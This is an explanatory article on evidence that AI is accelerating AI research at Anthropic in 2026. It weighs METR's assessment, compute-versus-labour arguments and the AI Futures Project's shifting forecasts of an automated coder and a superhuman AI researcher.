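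METR studied whether something like this had begun at Anthropic. From August to October 2026, a small team examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. The main public measurement is the AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. Bot Mutiny reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. This weakens one of the two explanations Todd had favoured.

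METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so outsiders can't check it. The 80% figure is therefore a judgment by people who saw the data, and METR calls it substantially uncertain. The measurement covers well-specified tasks, and models may improve faster on these than on ordinary work.

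Public scores show a similar acceleration. On the ECI, the score of Anthropic's best model rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then by about 22 points a year until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The second rate is 1.7 times the first, though each score has a margin of error of about 3 points.

Doubling the pace of overall progress would require a much larger speedup in research because, as Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, better methods supply only part of the growth in effective compute. In the middle projection, effective compute grows 12-fold a year, so doubling the pace means growing 12², or 144-fold, a year. If training compute still grows only 4-fold, efficiency has to grow 36-fold instead of 3-fold, which is more than three times as fast on a logarithmic scale. Cotra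 estimates 2.5 to 3 times under slightly different assumptions, and uses a range of 2 to 3.

Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiment compute are equally important and only labour increases, progress rises with the square root of labour. Making efficiency grow 2 to 3 times as fast then takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra guesses that it now really takes about 10 times as much, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold gain, but such reports are weak evidence. As Todd points out, METR once found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them.

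Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects to the assumption that only labour sped up. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more chips for experiments. In the formula Tadepalli uses, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain even when nothing else has changed. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below 50%. METR's finding about training compute doesn't necessarily refute this, since a company can expand its experiments without training larger models. But the objection relies on Anthropic's incentives, and the company has not published how much its experiment compute grew.

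### Was it the same speed-up, a year later?

nostalgebraist, who suspects that large-scale RL rather than AI help caused Anthropic's acceleration, also argues from the pace of the industry as a whole. If AI coding agents had added a new source of progress on top of reasoning models, one might expect the frontier to be moving four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, OpenAI and Anthropic each had a single 2-fold speed-up, about a year apart.

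When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9-fold to 1.4-fold, as one would expect if Anthropic had been slow earlier and was partly catching up. METR suggests two other reasons for the difference: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

The timing is harder to explain. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, and it scored more than 7 points above its predecessor on the ECI, so nostalgebraist's account requires a second, larger expansion of RL later that year. METR saw Anthropic's internal data on RL and still attributed most of the current acceleration to help from AI, although it thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. Both explanations could be right if RL started the acceleration and help from AI sustained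 it.

The two explanations lead to different forecasts because a change in training methods makes the line steeper once, while a feedback loop keeps making it steeper. A year of data is too little to distinguish them. Fable 5.2's high score is what a feedback loop would produce, but it is only one model.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three links: better models supply more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Davidson sees strong new evidence for the first link, since about two years' worth of ECI progress seems to have added a great deal of AI labour. The evidence for the second is weaker. A 2-fold acceleration without faster growth in training compute counts against the view that extra labour is almost useless without extra chips, but it doesn't test the more moderate view that chips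 would limit the acceleration to several times today's pace. If many of the best methods work only at larger scales, progress could still slow when compute growth does.

### The AI Futures Project's changing forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, includes this feedback in its model. The group became known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI automates AI research in 2027. Kokotajlo and his colleagues later clarified that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later.

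The group's model estimates how much effective compute AI would need to reach a milestone, then simulates how quickly developers will get there as AI takes over more of the research. One milestone is the automated coder, an AI so good that a company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model originally used METR's time horizon to estimate the effective compute needed for this milestone. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that this approach has a serious weakness, because nobody knows what horizon, if any, corresponds to an automated coder. They came to prefer an estimate of how much AI speeds up software engineers, and extrapolated the growth of the gain, meaning the speed-up minus 1. If the speed-up is 1.5, the gain is 0.5, and doubling the gain twice would bring the speed-up to 3.

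*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April 2026. Part of the change came from newer time-horizon data, and part from Kokotajlo's impression of Opus 4.6, which led him to cut the required horizon from three years to one. The August update moved the dates only slightly.

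METR's assessment then implied a speedup far above the model's forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026, which roughly corresponds to attributing 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration to AI. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the probability of this below 4%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Greenblatt, who had not worked on the model, had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

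The group now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The group gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its methods give a range of dates for the superhuman researcher:

| Method | Forecast |
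|---|---|
| Original model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

These methods are not fully independent, since most use data from Anthropic and several use the same assessment by METR. The earliest date comes from a model that had just failed a test. Keeping only the simulations that match a speed-up of 1.7 leaves a small, unusual set in which AI was already very good at research. When Lifland and colleagues also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast date moved later. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and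 they say errors are possible but unlikely to change the main conclusions.

### Reasons to expect slower progress

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, argued for slower progress in *The Case for Multi-Decade AI Timelines* (2025). At the time, he expected AI to be able to do all remote work only around 2045. He argued that training compute has grown enormously since 2012 but can't keep growing that way for long, because spending would become a noticeable share of the whole economy. In his view, better algorithms will not make up the difference, because researchers need large experiments to find them. He also considered success at mathematics and programming a poor guide to work that requires following a long project, handling unfamiliar situations or using a computer as flexibly as a person does.

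METR's assessment counts against the strongest version of the argument about experiments, since progress at Anthropic seems to have sped up without faster growth in training compute. It is much weaker evidence about the other two arguments. Compute was still growing quickly throughout the period METR studied, so nobody has yet seen how AI-assisted research fares once that growth stops. The AECI also consists of tasks with clear instructions and checkable answers, the kind Erdil expected AI to do well on.
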